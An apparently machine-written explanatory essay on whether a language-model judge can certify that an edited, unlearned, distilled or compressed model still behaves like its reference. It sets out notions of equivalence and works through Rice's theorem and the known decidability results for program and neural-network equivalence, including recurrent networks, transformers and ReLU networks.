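# Can a language-model judge certify that an edited or unlearned model still behaves like its reference?

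## Changed models, their references and the judges that compare them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers fit during training. Developers usually change the weights afterwards to correct a fact, add a skill, shrink the model so it is cheaper to run, or remove material they had no right to use. They often say that the changed model otherwise behaves like the original.

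The changed model is the one produced by editing or unlearning, and the reference model is the one whose behaviour it should match. A certificate states that the two are equivalent in a named sense, on named inputs, with a stated chance of error. The evidence for it often comes from an LLM judge, a third language model that grades or compares the outputs of the other two. Whether that evidence can be good enough depends first on what the developer changed and what the changed model should match.

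### Kinds of change, and the reference for each

Knowledge editing replaces particular facts. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), the edited model should answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" whether a user asks who is president of Mexico or who currently leads the country. Any change in its answers to unrelated questions counts as a violation, so the reference is the predecessor, the model before the edit.

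It is hard to edit a model without changing its other behavior. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, wrote 3,000 facts into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by adjusting a single matrix in one layer. Standard training raises the probability of the new answer but doesn't limit how the remaining probability shifts among the other answers. Over thousands of edits, this drift can affect prompts unrelated to the edited facts, so *KLOD* adds penalties for changing the rest of the distribution.

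Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical dialogues or text in a company's house style. Outside the new task, the reference is again the predecessor, but a developer with several earlier models has to say which one, because the comparison can depend on the choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour.

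In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is the reference for whatever behaviour the student should copy. Compression, such as storing each weight with fewer bits, should leave behaviour unchanged, so the uncompressed original is the reference for everything the compressed model does.

Unlearning should remove the influence of part of the training data, the forget set, and keep that of the remainder, the retain set. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists privacy, copyright, efficiency and ethics as the motives. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as running the original training algorithm again on the retain set alone. The model this would produce, called the retrained model, is the ideal reference for unlearning, but it may not exist.

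Developers look for alternatives to retraining because it takes so much computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to imitate the effect of retraining Llama2-7b without the Harry Potter books. The model's original training had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, and their procedure took about one. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books to find which words became more probable. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the series, with a generic substitute for each. They used both sources to estimate what a model that had never seen the books might have predicted at each point in the text, then fine-tuned the original model on those predictions. Given the opening "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the changed model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon".

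An unlearned model thus has two references. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) requires the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the forgotten data and to keep the original model's performance everywhere else. A model retrained without that data is the reference for the first requirement, and the original is the reference for the second. The original already exists, but it only approximates the retrained model on unrelated prompts, because a model that had never seen the forgotten data would probably differ a little there too. The retrained model can also be unavailable for reasons other than cost, since the result of many unlearning methods depends on the order in which the developers trained the model.

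In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared three changed models with the models they started from to see how far the changes spread. For each pair, they collected answers to the same prompts and had one language model describe how the answers within a topic differed. A second language model then scored fresh answers to test whether the description helped tell the two models apart. On 135 topics of personality and values, an average of 108 descriptions passed for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 41 for a model with ten edited facts, and none for the Harry Potter model.

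The edited model is the most instructive because a conventional yes/no questionnaire had detected almost no change, yet the model's longer answers often digressed to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The Harry Potter model passed the personality topics cleanly but left more blanks and made more factual errors when completing sentences about people and other named entities, although the effect was mild. The distilled model more often rejected harm and described itself as an AI without goals of its own. This is a side effect if the reference is the starting model, but it may be faithful copying if the reference is the teacher.

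### What a judge receives and returns

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic form of an LLM judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being evaluated, C is the context the evaluator supplies, such as grading instructions or a model answer, and ŷ is the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints typical instructions. Under one, the judge scores a single response from 1 to 10, and under another, it chooses the better of two responses. A further format adds a reference answer against which the judge rates the response. When the judge compares two models, x is a pair of answers to the same prompt.

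The judge receives only text, not the weights of either model, the training data, or the probabilities of answers that neither model produced. You et al. describe newer judges that run code or look up sources before giving a verdict. Such a judge could in principle send further prompts to both models, but it would still have only a finite sample of their behaviour.

Developers use LLM judges because the alternatives are worse at scale. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic measures such as exact string matching are cheap, but they need a fixed target and would count two answers as different if they gave the same content in different words. An LLM judge can apply an instruction like "ignore wording, compare the advice" to thousands of pairs. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, for example, an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions against each tested model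 and a separate judge model scores the behaviour, according to the third-party notes *Automated Behavioral Audit*.

A language-model judge can be wrong. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to grade completions of 300 prompts for traces of the books, found it inaccurate, and inspected the final model's completions by hand. That was a 2023 model and current ones are far stronger, but Pope and colleagues still treat the judge as a noisy measuring device. The result also depends on what the judge is instructed to compare. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compares an unlearned model with its original by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge picks the unlearned model's answer as the better one. A win rate of 50% means that neither model is better on balance, but the two could still answer every prompt differently.

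### Three senses of "behaves the same"

Fix the decoding settings, meaning the rule by which software picks tokens from the probabilities. If the rule is always to take the most probable token, each model computes a function from prompts to outputs, f for the reference model and g for the changed one. Exact equivalence then means:

f(x) = g(x) for every possible prompt x

If behaving like the reference means producing identical output on every prompt, a model fails if its output differs by one comma on one prompt. If the software samples tokens at random, even a model compared with itself fails, unless the random seed counts as part of the input.

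Distributional equivalence suits sampled outputs better. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model produces the complete output y on prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the changed model. The total variation distance between them, with the sum running over all outputs y, is:

TV(x) = ½ Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|

The total variation distance TV(x) is 0 when the two models' output distributions coincide and 1 when they share no output. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the models and shows a single output from it. The best possible guess about which model produced it is right with probability ½ + ½ TV(x). At a distance of 0.02 that is 51%, and no judge, human or machine, can do better from that one output.

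A developer can require a small distance in the worst case or on average:

- Worst case: TV(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.
- Average: the mean of TV(x) is at most ε when prompts come from a stated distribution.

The unlearning literature includes both exact and approximate standards for matching a retrained model. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes exact unlearning as distributional identity with the retrained model, which leaves no tolerance. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask only that the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set be at most ε.

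Equivalence within a margin is about a score. Give each output a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a correct answer, and let S(P) and S(Q) be the two models' average scores over a stated distribution of prompts. The condition is:

|S(P) − S(Q)| ≤ m, for a margin m declared in advance

Eldan and Russinovich called their model's benchmark performance "almost unaffected" without declaring a margin in advance. The largest drop on their seven benchmarks was 2.3 points, which is inside a margin of three points but outside a margin of two. Omitting the margin is normal practice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 public claims that a compressed model matched its original and found no margin declared in advance for any of them. Even with a margin, the test has to show that the true difference lies inside it, and failing to find a difference does not show that.

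Each of these conditions is weaker than the one before. If f and g agree everywhere, the distance is 0 on every prompt. A bound on the worst prompt is also a bound on the average. The expected score on a prompt can differ by at most TV(x), so if the average distance is ε, the average scores differ by at most ε. None of the converses holds, and an example with two prompts shows this. Suppose the reference model always answers prompt 1 correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to prompt 2.

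| Changed model | Share of prompts 1 and 2 | Exact equivalence | Largest TV | Average TV | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong on 1, right on 2 | 50%, 50% | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: right on 1 in 99% of samples, unchanged on 2 | 50%, 50% | no | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| C: unchanged on 1, right on 2 | 99%, 1% | no | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With every tolerance set at 0.02, Model A passes on accuracy with a difference of zero, although it never gives the reference model's answer. Model B fails only exact equivalence. Model C passes on average but fails in the worst case. It may be the model to worry about, because the rare prompt could be a question about a drug dose, and the answer could as easily have changed from right to wrong.

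Model A has many real relatives. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the compressed model and its baseline had identical accuracy, and in 128 of those 145 they still got different items right. Jeong and colleagues report a similar split for an earlier editing method. After 3,000 edits, a Llama model's average on five general benchmarks was 62.10, against 62.11 before. They also measured locality, which on prompts unrelated to the edits is the average share of token positions where the edited model's most probable token is the same as the predecessor's:

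locality = average over prompts of (positions with the same top token ÷ all positions)

It was 51%. The figures do not conflict, because the benchmarks and the unrelated prompts were different questions, but a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the second figure.

### Where the two models should match

A claim that an edited or unlearned model still behaves like its reference has to specify the prompts on which the two should match, because matching on every prompt would mean that the procedure had done nothing. It is not always obvious which prompts these are. If an edit changes the answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?", the answer to "Who was president of Mexico before the current one?" has to change too, even though the second question is not a paraphrase of the first.

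When asked for famous fictional schools, the model trained to forget the Harry Potter books still listed Hogwarts, but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich counted the mention as a leak. The original model had also named Hogwarts, with the right books, so a judge could defend either "same" or "different". A retrained model might also have named the school, since encyclopedia articles about the books could remain in the retain set. Reading the outputs more closely can't settle such a case, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the answer to that prompt should match the reference's, and what counts as a match.

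Suppose a developer has made an assistant unlearn one book series. The predecessor is still available, and a retrained model would cost too much. The developer wants to certify that the changed assistant behaves like its predecessor on prompts unrelated to the books. To test this, the developer draws 1,000 such prompts from the assistant's ordinary traffic, collects one answer per prompt from each model, and has an LLM judge label each pair of answers "same" or "different".

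There are two reasons to think that a language-model judge cannot certify that a changed model still behaves like its reference. First, whether two programs always produce the same output is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every pair of programs. A language model together with its decoding software is a program, and the judge is an algorithm. Second, LLM judges make mistakes, as do equivalence classifiers, which are models trained to read two programs and predict whether they always produce the same output. Does either reason rule out the developer's certificate?

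## What Rice's theorem says about comparing programs

The proof that no algorithm can compare every pair of programs starts with a simpler problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or run forever.

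Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the standard proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given program stops on a given input. If some procedure H could always decide this correctly, a programmer could use it to write a program q that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever. If H returns no, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H says it doesn't, so H cannot always be correct. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which many textbooks credit with the result. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952 and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958, although Turing had already proved an equivalent result about whether a program ever prints a given symbol.

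### From halting to almost any behaviour

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the trouble extends far beyond halting. In its modern form, Rice's theorem covers any property of programs that meets two conditions:

- The property depends only on the function that the program computes. If two programs run forever on the same inputs and give the same output on all others, then both have the property or neither does.
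- At least one program has the property and at least one lacks it.

Rice's theorem applies to a property if it depends only on what a program computes, and if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" fails the first condition because it depends on the program's text, and it can be decided by counting the lines. "Returns 0 on every input" meets both conditions, so it is undecidable. Both conditions need to be checked for each property. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues, contrary to earlier work, that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

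*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem via Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a short proof. It relies on the known result that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial with integer coefficients, whether some choice of natural numbers makes it zero. The proof starts with a property, a program e₁ that has it and a program e₀ that lacks it. For any polynomial D, it constructs two programs, S₁ and S₀, that search through all combinations of natural numbers for one that makes D zero. If they find one, S₁ then behaves like e₁ and S₀ like e₀.

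If D has a solution, S₁ has the property and S₀ lacks it, so a correct decider would give different answers for the two. If D has no solution, both programs search forever on every input, so they compute the same function and the decider must give the same answer for both. Comparing its two answers would therefore determine whether D has a solution, which no algorithm can do for every D. Brossard also wrote the argument in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

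"Computes the same function as this reference program" meets both conditions of Rice's theorem. If two programs compute the same function, either both match the reference or neither does. The reference matches itself, but a copy with one output altered doesn't. So the comparison is undecidable even when the reference is fixed in advance, however simple it is. For example, no general method can determine whether any given program returns 0 on every input.

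### Programs that always stop

One might suspect that endless loops cause all the difficulty, and that it would vanish if every program under comparison were sure to stop. A direct proof shows that it doesn't. Let f be a reference program that stops on every input, and number the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Take any program M with an input w, and build a new program g that does the following on input n:

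1. Run M on w for n steps.
2. If M has not stopped by then, return f(n), the reference's own answer.
3. If M has stopped, return f(n) + 1.

In symbols:

g(n) = f(n) if M is still running on w after n steps, and f(n) + 1 otherwise

The program g always stops, because it never runs M for more than n steps. If M never stops on w, g gives the same answer as the reference on every input. If M stops at step t, the two agree on every input below t and differ from t onwards. An algorithm that could decide whether f and g agree on every input would therefore decide whether M stops on w, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) gives essentially this proof, with the program that always returns 0 as the reference.

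The direct proof is necessary because the modern form of Rice's theorem fails for programs that are certain to stop. The property "returns 0 on input 5" meets both conditions, yet one can decide it by running the program on 5. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) characterises the properties that remain decidable in such restricted classes. These include facts about finitely many outputs and certain limits on how complex the outputs may become, but the construction of g shows that sameness is not one of them. Rice did extend the original theorem to programs that always stop, but that version concerned the set of values a program produces over all inputs, regardless of which input produced which value. It did not cover the output on input 5, so it does not contradict the example.

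### Confirming a difference and confirming sameness

Suppose M stops at step 1,000,000. A tester who runs f and g on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on will see a million agreements and then a difference. Anyone can then prove that the programs differ by running both on that input. If M never stops, the tester will see agreement on every input, but the results so far will never rule out a difference on the next one.

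For programs that always stop, a search through the inputs eventually confirms every true difference. Computer scientists call a question semi-decidable when some procedure confirms every "yes" in this way but may run forever on a "no". Sameness isn't even semi-decidable. If a procedure eventually confirmed every true case of sameness, one could alternate its steps with the search for a difference. One of the two would have to finish, so together they would decide whether any two programs are the same, which is impossible. It follows that no single system of checkable proofs can cover every true case of sameness, because a computer could then confirm each case by searching through the proofs one by one. Many individual pairs can still be proved the same, such as a program that computes x + x and one that computes 2x.

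Even a difference between two unrestricted programs is not guaranteed to be found. The programs might differ only in that one returns an answer on some input while the other runs forever, and waiting for a finite time can't show that a program will run forever. Matos places comparing unrestricted programs one level higher on a standard scale of undecidability than comparing programs that always stop.

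### Asking for an input that separates the programs

*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) presents a training method for language models based on this asymmetry. One model, Alice, receives a program P and writes a variant Q and a diverging input, meaning one on which P and Q give different results. A computer runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference. A second model, Bob, then sees P and Q and has to find its own diverging input.

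Rice's theorem implies that Bob could not always decide correctly whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. In the game, P and Q always differ, so the difficulty is in finding an input on which they differ. This is often possible in principle. If both programs halt with different outputs on some input, Bob can run them on all inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time, until their finished results for the same input disagree.

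In the remaining case, only one of the two programs stops on each input where they diverge. Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find a diverging input for every such pair. From any program A and input n, they build two programs, P and Q. On input 0, P runs A on n and then returns 1. On any other input, P loops forever. Q returns 1 on input 0, and on any larger input x it does what P does on x − 1.

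| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Larger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops on n | both return 1 | P loops, Q returns 1 | both loop |
| A never stops on n | P loops, Q returns 1 | both loop | both loop |

The two programs always differ on exactly one input, which is 1 if A stops and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect Bob could name that input and so solve the halting problem, even if he were only given pairs of programs guaranteed to differ.

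The game cuts every program off after a randomly chosen 2.5 to 5.5 seconds and treats a timeout as a result, so no program runs forever. Miceli Barone and colleagues describe inequivalence as semi-decidable, which is true with such a limit or for programs that always stop, but not for programs in general. With the limit in place, a Bob with unlimited time could try every input, but they argue that a perfect Bob is still impossible if it has to finish within the same time limit as the programs it examines.

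A difference between two programs can also be easy to confirm but infeasible to find. Alice could write a Q that copies P except on inputs with one particular value of SHA3-256, a cryptographic function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. She picks an input first and uses its value, so she can show anyone the difference in a moment. Bob, who doesn't know the input, would have to search for longer than the age of the universe. If a judge finds an input on which the programs differ, that is excellent evidence, because anyone can check it without trusting the judge. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the programs behave the same, and its strength depends on how well the search covered the inputs that matter.

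### What follows for an equivalence classifier

An equivalence classifier is an algorithm, so if it always answers "same" or "different", it must be wrong on infinitely many pairs of programs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a new program could look up those pairs in a table of correct answers and run the classifier on all the others. The new program would be right on every pair, and Rice's theorem rules out any such program. The argument holds even if nobody knows which pairs belong in the table, because the theorem rules out the program's existence. More training can remove particular errors, but infinitely many will always remain.

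Randomness doesn't help a classifier get around this limit. Suppose a classifier that tosses coins had a chance above one half of being right on every pair. A deterministic program could go through the possible sequences of tosses, add up the probability of each answer, and stop when one answer passes one half. That program would be right on every pair. By the same table argument, every randomised classifier has infinitely many pairs on which its chance of being right is one half or less.

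The theorem gives no error rate for the pairs of programs that a developer will actually compare. In a numbered list of all pairs, a classifier that erred only on pairs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, would make infinitely many errors, but only 20 among the first million pairs. Another classifier might be wrong on nearly every pair. The theorem is compatible with both. The error rate on a developer's pairs depends on where those pairs come from, and only measurement can supply it. Rice acknowledged in 1953 that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

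Compilers translate source code into machine instructions and look for ways to make the code shorter and faster. No algorithm can find every possible improvement, but Meyer and Ritchie (1967) judged in *The complexity of loop programs* that "the non-existence of a perfect algorithm is not much of an obstacle" to improving large classes of common programs.

The theorem implies that any classifier will give a wrong answer or no answer for some pairs, but it doesn't determine which kind of error the classifier makes. A classifier that answers "different" for every pair is useless, but it never commits a false acceptance, the error of calling a differing pair the same. Undecidability therefore doesn't force anyone to issue a false certificate.

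### How verification tools manage

Engineers who verify programs usually prefer a checker that sometimes gives no answer to one that sometimes gives a wrong answer. A checker is sound if it never accepts two programs that behave differently, and incomplete if it fails to accept some pairs that behave the same. Every sound checker for programs in general is incomplete.

Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly is a huge task. Translation validation, for example, instead checks each translation separately by comparing the code before and after compilation. A typical validator generates a logical formula stating that some input makes the two versions differ, and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds such an input, that input proves the translation wrong. If the solver proves that none exists, the translation is right. If the solver runs out of time, the validator reports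 "unknown".

If a compiler replaces x × 2 with x + x, the solver can show that both give the same result for every input. Replacing (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x can change the result, because computers often store whole numbers in 32 binary digits and drop whatever doesn't fit. When x is 2,147,483,648, doubling it then gives 0, and half of 0 is 0, not x. Tests that try only small numbers would miss this, because the two versions agree on every input below 2,147,483,648.

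Loops are harder, because the proof has to cover any number of repetitions. The validator has to find a relation between the variables of the two versions that holds after every repetition, and no method always finds one. Some validators check only the first few repetitions, so their verdict covers only those. When the result is "unknown", the compiler can keep the original code, which is slower but still correct.

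A validator can also have the compiler supply the missing relation, or a complete proof, and then only check it. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or luck, but checking one is a routine that always ends, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Miceli Barone and colleagues describe a successor to their game that accepts proofs written for Liquid Haskell, a verification tool for Haskell, as certificates of equivalence, and still uses diverging inputs as certificates of difference. The method works only for languages with mature verification tools.

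The remaining option is to restrict the programs. Meyer and Ritchie studied a tiny language whose instructions can copy a number, add one, set a number to zero, and repeat a block. The program fixes the number of repetitions before the block starts, so every program stops. Even so, they proved that no perfect code improver exists for this language. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) gives an algorithm that decides equivalence for programs with no loop inside another loop, and reports that the problem is unsolvable once programs may nest loops two deep. The decidable class is narrow. Its programs can double a number but can't multiply two numbers, because that takes a loop within a loop.

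Another way to restrict programs is to cap their resources instead of limiting the language they are written in. Brossard notes that if every program must finish within a fixed number of steps and use no more than a fixed number of internal states, exhaustive enumeration decides the properties that Rice's theorem makes undecidable for programs in general. Comparing programs is then a finite task, though there may be far too many cases for any computer to check.

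## Whether the theorem applies to language models

Rice's theorem covers the class of all programs, but equivalence can be decidable for a narrower class, such as programs with no loop inside another loop. Language models also belong to a narrow class, because they compute each token with a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. Whether an algorithm can decide equivalence for them depends on their mathematical description, above all on how precisely they store numbers and how much text they can take as input.

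| Kind of model | Precision of its numbers | Inputs | Can an algorithm decide equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | exact fractions | texts of any length | no |
| Transformer | grows with the text | texts of any length | no |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | fixed | texts of any length | yes, with exponential memory |
| Language model as deployed | fixed | texts up to a maximum length | yes, by trying every prompt |
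| ReLU network | exact fractions | a region of numerical inputs | yes, but no fast general method is known |
| Agent | fixed | unlimited steps and external memory | no |

### Recurrent networks with exact arithmetic

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. Most neural language models worked this way before transformers replaced them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017), Chen, Gilroy and colleagues studied a simple version with one layer, weights that are fractions, and a hidden state computed without rounding. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens and the end marker. Two networks are equivalent if they give every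 text the same probability. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether two such networks are equivalent for every pair.

Their proof builds on a construction that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in 1995, in which a recurrent network simulates an arbitrary program. The network keeps the program's whole memory in the digits of its hidden numbers and carries out one step of the program for each token it reads. Chen and colleagues take any program M and build such a network for texts that consist of a single repeated letter, a. Two of its units always hold equal values, except that if M stops at step T, they differ by 1 at that step. The network uses this difference, d, as its score for ending the text, and the letter a always scores 0. The usual formula turns the scores into a probability:

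P(end) = e^d / (e^d + 1)

While M runs, d is 0 and the network gives probability ½ to ending and ½ to another "a". If M stops, d is 1 at that step and the probability of ending rises to about 0.73. The reference is a trivial network that always gives ½ to each. The two networks are equivalent exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem.

The two networks can be very close without being equivalent. If M stops at step T, they differ only on texts of at least T letters, which the reference produces with probability 2^−T. Starting from an empty prompt, the total variation distance between their outputs is about 0.23 × 2^−T, or roughly two parts in ten million when T is 20. A developer who needs this distance to be at most 0.02 can check by running M for three steps, because if M stops any later, the distance is below 0.02. But if the distance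 must be at most 0.02 on every prompt, the question is undecidable again, because a prompt of T letters brings both networks to the step where they differ by 0.23.

The proof also needs the hidden numbers to have as many digits as the simulated program's memory requires, but on real hardware each has a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D hidden numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. Any difference between two such networks must show up on some text no longer than the number of pairs of states, so comparing them is a finite task. The task is still enormous, because a network with 1,000 hidden numbers of 16 bits can have about 10^4,816 states.

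### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to bring information to every position in the text from other positions. The network scores the positions and takes a weighted average of the information at them. The weights usually come from a formula called softmax, which makes every weight greater than zero.

Theorists often simplify the problem by studying transformers that read a text and answer yes or no, and asking whether a given transformer answers yes to at least one text. This is a special case of equivalence, because it means checking whether the transformer ever differs from one that always answers no. If no algorithm can decide this special case, none can decide equivalence in general.

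Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that the special case is undecidable even for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. Like Brossard's proof of Rice's theorem, their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a polynomial has a solution in natural numbers. A text can encode a candidate solution by how many times each letter appears in it. For the polynomial x² − 2y² − 1, let x be the number of a's and y the number of b's. The text "aaabb" then encodes x = 3 and y = 2, which is a solution because 9 − 8 − 1 = 0.

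The transformer multiplies by averaging. Suppose the text has n positions, including an end marker, and x of them hold an a. The transformer puts a 1 at every a and a 0 elsewhere. If attention gives all positions equal weight, the average is x/n. The transformer then puts that average at every a and a 0 elsewhere, and averages again to get x²/n². By repeating this and adding up the terms, it can compute any polynomial up to a positive factor, which doesn't affect whether the result is zero. The transformer answers yes if the result is zero, so it answers yes to some text exactly when the polynomial has a solution.

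Fractions such as x²/n² need more digits as the text gets longer, though the number of digits can grow very slowly. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) had already shown that, for transformers with a richer encoding of positions, the problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. But undecidability requires some growth, and a deployed model uses a fixed number of bits.

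Training can produce networks that come close to doing the calculation the undecidability proof requires. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small transformers to tell whether the number of b's in a text was at most the number of a's raised to a power from 1 to 5. The networks were right on at least 99% of test texts of up to 500 letters and on at least 94% of texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. However, the proof requires the calculation to be exactly right at every length, and these networks made some errors.

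Equivalence is decidable for texts of any length once the precision is fixed. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved this for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position copies from the single highest-scoring position instead of averaging. These transformers can recognise every set of texts that a fixed-precision softmax transformer can. Because only finitely many different numbers can occur in their calculations, an algorithm can translate each transformer into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every b comes right after an a". A known method can then search for a text that satisfies one formula but not the other.

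The problem is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory exponential in the size of the transformers, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential. For deterministic finite automata, which are much simpler machines for recognising texts, an algorithm can decide equivalence in polynomial time.

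The general problem is so hard because a small transformer can check a very long count. For example, a text might list the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, with a separator after each. At each separator, the transformer can use attention to check that the latest number is exactly one more than the number before it. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend this idea to build transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but which reject every text shorter than 2^(2^n) tokens and accept some longer one. For n = 10, that length is more than 10^308. Such a transformer is not equivalent to one that rejects every text, but the two agree on every text that anyone could write down. The general problem is therefore hard partly because it includes differences that no user could encounter.

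The exact difficulty for softmax attention with fixed precision is still open, because an equivalent transformer with hard attention might be much larger or smaller. The result also assumes that the computer adds numbers in a fixed order. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, so a server that changes the order can produce slightly different outputs from the same weights. A developer therefore has to fix the order before claiming exact equivalence.

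### When prompts have a maximum length

Every deployed model has a limit on the length of the text it can process. Suppose a model has 100,000 different tokens and accepts prompts of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible prompts is:

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

If answers also have a maximum length, every run ends, and the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that decides exact equivalence. The algorithm can run both models on every prompt and compare their answers. If the software samples its answers, the algorithm can instead compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each next token.

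Nobody could run the algorithm to the end. At a maximum length of a million tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possible prompts. If each of the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered fewer than 10^110.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied the problem of whether any text makes a transformer answer yes. They showed that limiting the text's length makes this problem decidable for every class of transformers whose outputs a computer can calculate. For sufficiently expressive classes, it is NP-complete when the size of the problem grows in step with the permitted length. This means that anyone can quickly check whether a given text makes the transformer answer yes, but no known method finds such a text quickly in every case. Testing two models for exact equivalence on prompts of limited length is similar,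 because anyone can quickly check a prompt on which they are supposed to differ, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

A proof can still be possible when the number of inputs is large. The solvers in translation validation analyze the structure of two programs instead of trying inputs one at a time. How far similar methods extend to neural networks is an empirical question.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

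Most work on proving neural networks equivalent concerns feedforward networks built from ReLU units. These networks take a fixed list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Equivalence is decidable for these networks, even though their inputs can be any real numbers in some region and there are infinitely many to check. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, each network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming finds the largest difference between the two formulas. With n units in total, there are at most 2^n patterns to check.

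*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that approximate equivalence, meaning that the outputs always differ by less than a tolerance ε, is coNP-complete for these networks. A difference can be confirmed quickly given the right evidence, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that there is none. The proof had a gap because it used an input on which the networks differ as the evidence, and writing down such an input might take too many digits. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) notes that the pattern of active units can serve as the evidence instead, since linear programming recovers an input from it. It also proves the same result for a looser requirement, that both networks always rank the same class first.

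In 2021, one of the two main approaches could handle a pair of digit-recognition networks with 84 ReLU units in total. These units have up to 2^84 (about 2 × 10^25) on/off patterns, but within a small region of inputs most units stay on or stay off, so a verifier can skip nearly all of the patterns.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues improved on this with a tool called VeryDiff, which uses the similarity between the two networks. A general verifier can bound each network's outputs separately and subtract, but the two sets of approximation errors then add up. VeryDiff also bounds the difference itself, layer by layer, and this bound starts small and grows slowly if the weights are nearly the same. In tests on networks from which the researchers had removed some units or connections, VeryDiff proved 150 collision-avoidance comparisons equivalent within the tolerance, against 121 for α,β-CROWN, a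 leading general verifier. On digit recognition it proved 352 against 175, though α,β-CROWN found more of the real differences there, 110 against 62.

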